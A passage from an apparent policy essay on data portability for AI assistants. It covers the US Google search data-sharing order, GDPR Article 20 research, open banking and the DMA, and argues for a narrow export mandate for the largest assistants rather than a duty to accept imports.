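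In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors. He had ruled a year earlier that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The order is meant for companies that compete or plan to compete in general search, which could include AI developers with search products. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing during the appeal. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, written after the EU's July decision, describes the American courts as still working to impose their remedies.

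Neither order requires developers of AI assistants to share their users' conversations. If Allcott and colleagues' estimate for Bing is right, access to Google's data may do little to change the market.

### How portability rights have worked

Article 20 of the GDPR has made exports common without making switching easy. *Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021) examined what 182 services let users export and import. The most popular services offered more data and more ways to import it than smaller ones did, although the researchers had expected leading companies to export as little as possible to avoid helping competitors. They suggested that large companies risked little by being generous because no working system existed for sending data directly to a competitor.

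That study covered ordinary online services before ChatGPT, and it examined what companies offered, not how many people switched. Switching is harder to measure because a download may be a backup, and someone who copies a few notes by hand leaves no record of a transfer.

Open banking had more visible effects, including the rise in investment in financial start-ups that Babina and colleagues found. In Britain's more complete version, regulators required the nine largest banks to build common interfaces and pay for the organisation that designed them. A lender could connect once and then, with the customer's permission, receive records from any of those banks.

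Three conditions helped: the banks had to supply the data, the interfaces were standardised, and lenders wanted the data to help decide whom to lend to. Article 20 guarantees only the first. Babina and colleagues' study can't show how much each condition contributed, and it measured investment and borrowing, not how often people changed banks. The telephone number portability that Viard studied also depended on a shared technical system.

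AI assistants need a common interface for transferring data less than banks do, because a model can interpret an unfamiliar file. But the receiving company must still be willing to accept the file. When Google launched Gemini's import tools, people in the EU had a legal right to request their ChatGPT history but could not use the tools to upload it.

The DMA's results also depend on demand from developers who would receive the data. Around 40 developers use the gatekeepers' portability tools, which is a start, but few for services with hundreds of millions of users. The Commission says consumers and small businesses often don't know what the DMA allows them to do.

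### Should the law require more?

Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, argues for trying voluntary tools first. In September 2025 he considered AI fairly open, because people could usually download their chats and the main services were adopting shared protocols. He argues that companies can avoid complicated new rules if they develop good portability tools, but he expects regulators to step in if services start locking data up. His organisation partners with Google and Meta, which gives it practical knowledge of data transfers but also ties to companies that a mandate would affect.

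Events since then support part of his argument. Anthropic and Google introduced import tools within about six months, faster than a legislature would normally pass a law, let alone bring it into force. The tools rely on a prompt, so they needed no agreed format. When Anthropic reorganised Claude's memory in August 2026, it didn't have to ask a regulator to update a list of required fields.

But companies have much more reason to build import tools, which help them win customers, than export tools, which help customers leave. ChatGPT, which has the most users to lose and the fewest to gain, still has no import form for general memory. Voluntary exports can also get worse without anyone noticing. Earendil's complaint about encrypted reasoning and missing search results suggests this has already happened to developers.

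Google's archive import works because ChatGPT lets users download their chats, and the EU's GDPR requires OpenAI to offer Europeans something similar. OpenAI might have offered downloads without this law, but nobody can be sure it would keep doing so.

The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for exports. A narrow rule could combine the scope of the right of access with the format required by Article 20, so that users receive what an assistant has stated or inferred about them in a file that other software can read. It could use Utah's five-day deadline and apply only to the largest assistants, which would spare start-ups most of the cost. The rule would need to require only that the export be complete, documented and clear about which entries are inferences, and could leave developers to decide how an assistant organises its memory.

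Requiring companies to accept imports is harder to justify. A small developer might have no use for ten years of someone's chats and no safe place to keep them. A competitor that wants new customers will usually build an import tool anyway. The GDPR and Utah's amended act leave recipients free to refuse imports.

Live access to an assistant's memory of a user would prevent copies from going out of date, but it would also give attackers and careless companies a permanent way to reach that memory. Open banking manages a similar risk by letting only authorised companies connect. Assistants would need a comparable system before offering live access, and the Data Trust Registry has yet to work out how to vet transfers between AI services.

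A mandate could discourage some investment in memory, though an export rule should do so less than a duty to share pooled data. An export rule would also give users a right that companies can't withdraw, unlike a voluntary export tool. This matters to the translator because she decides today whether to spend a weekend setting up her ten client projects, but she may want to leave in two years, and the company could remove its export button before then.
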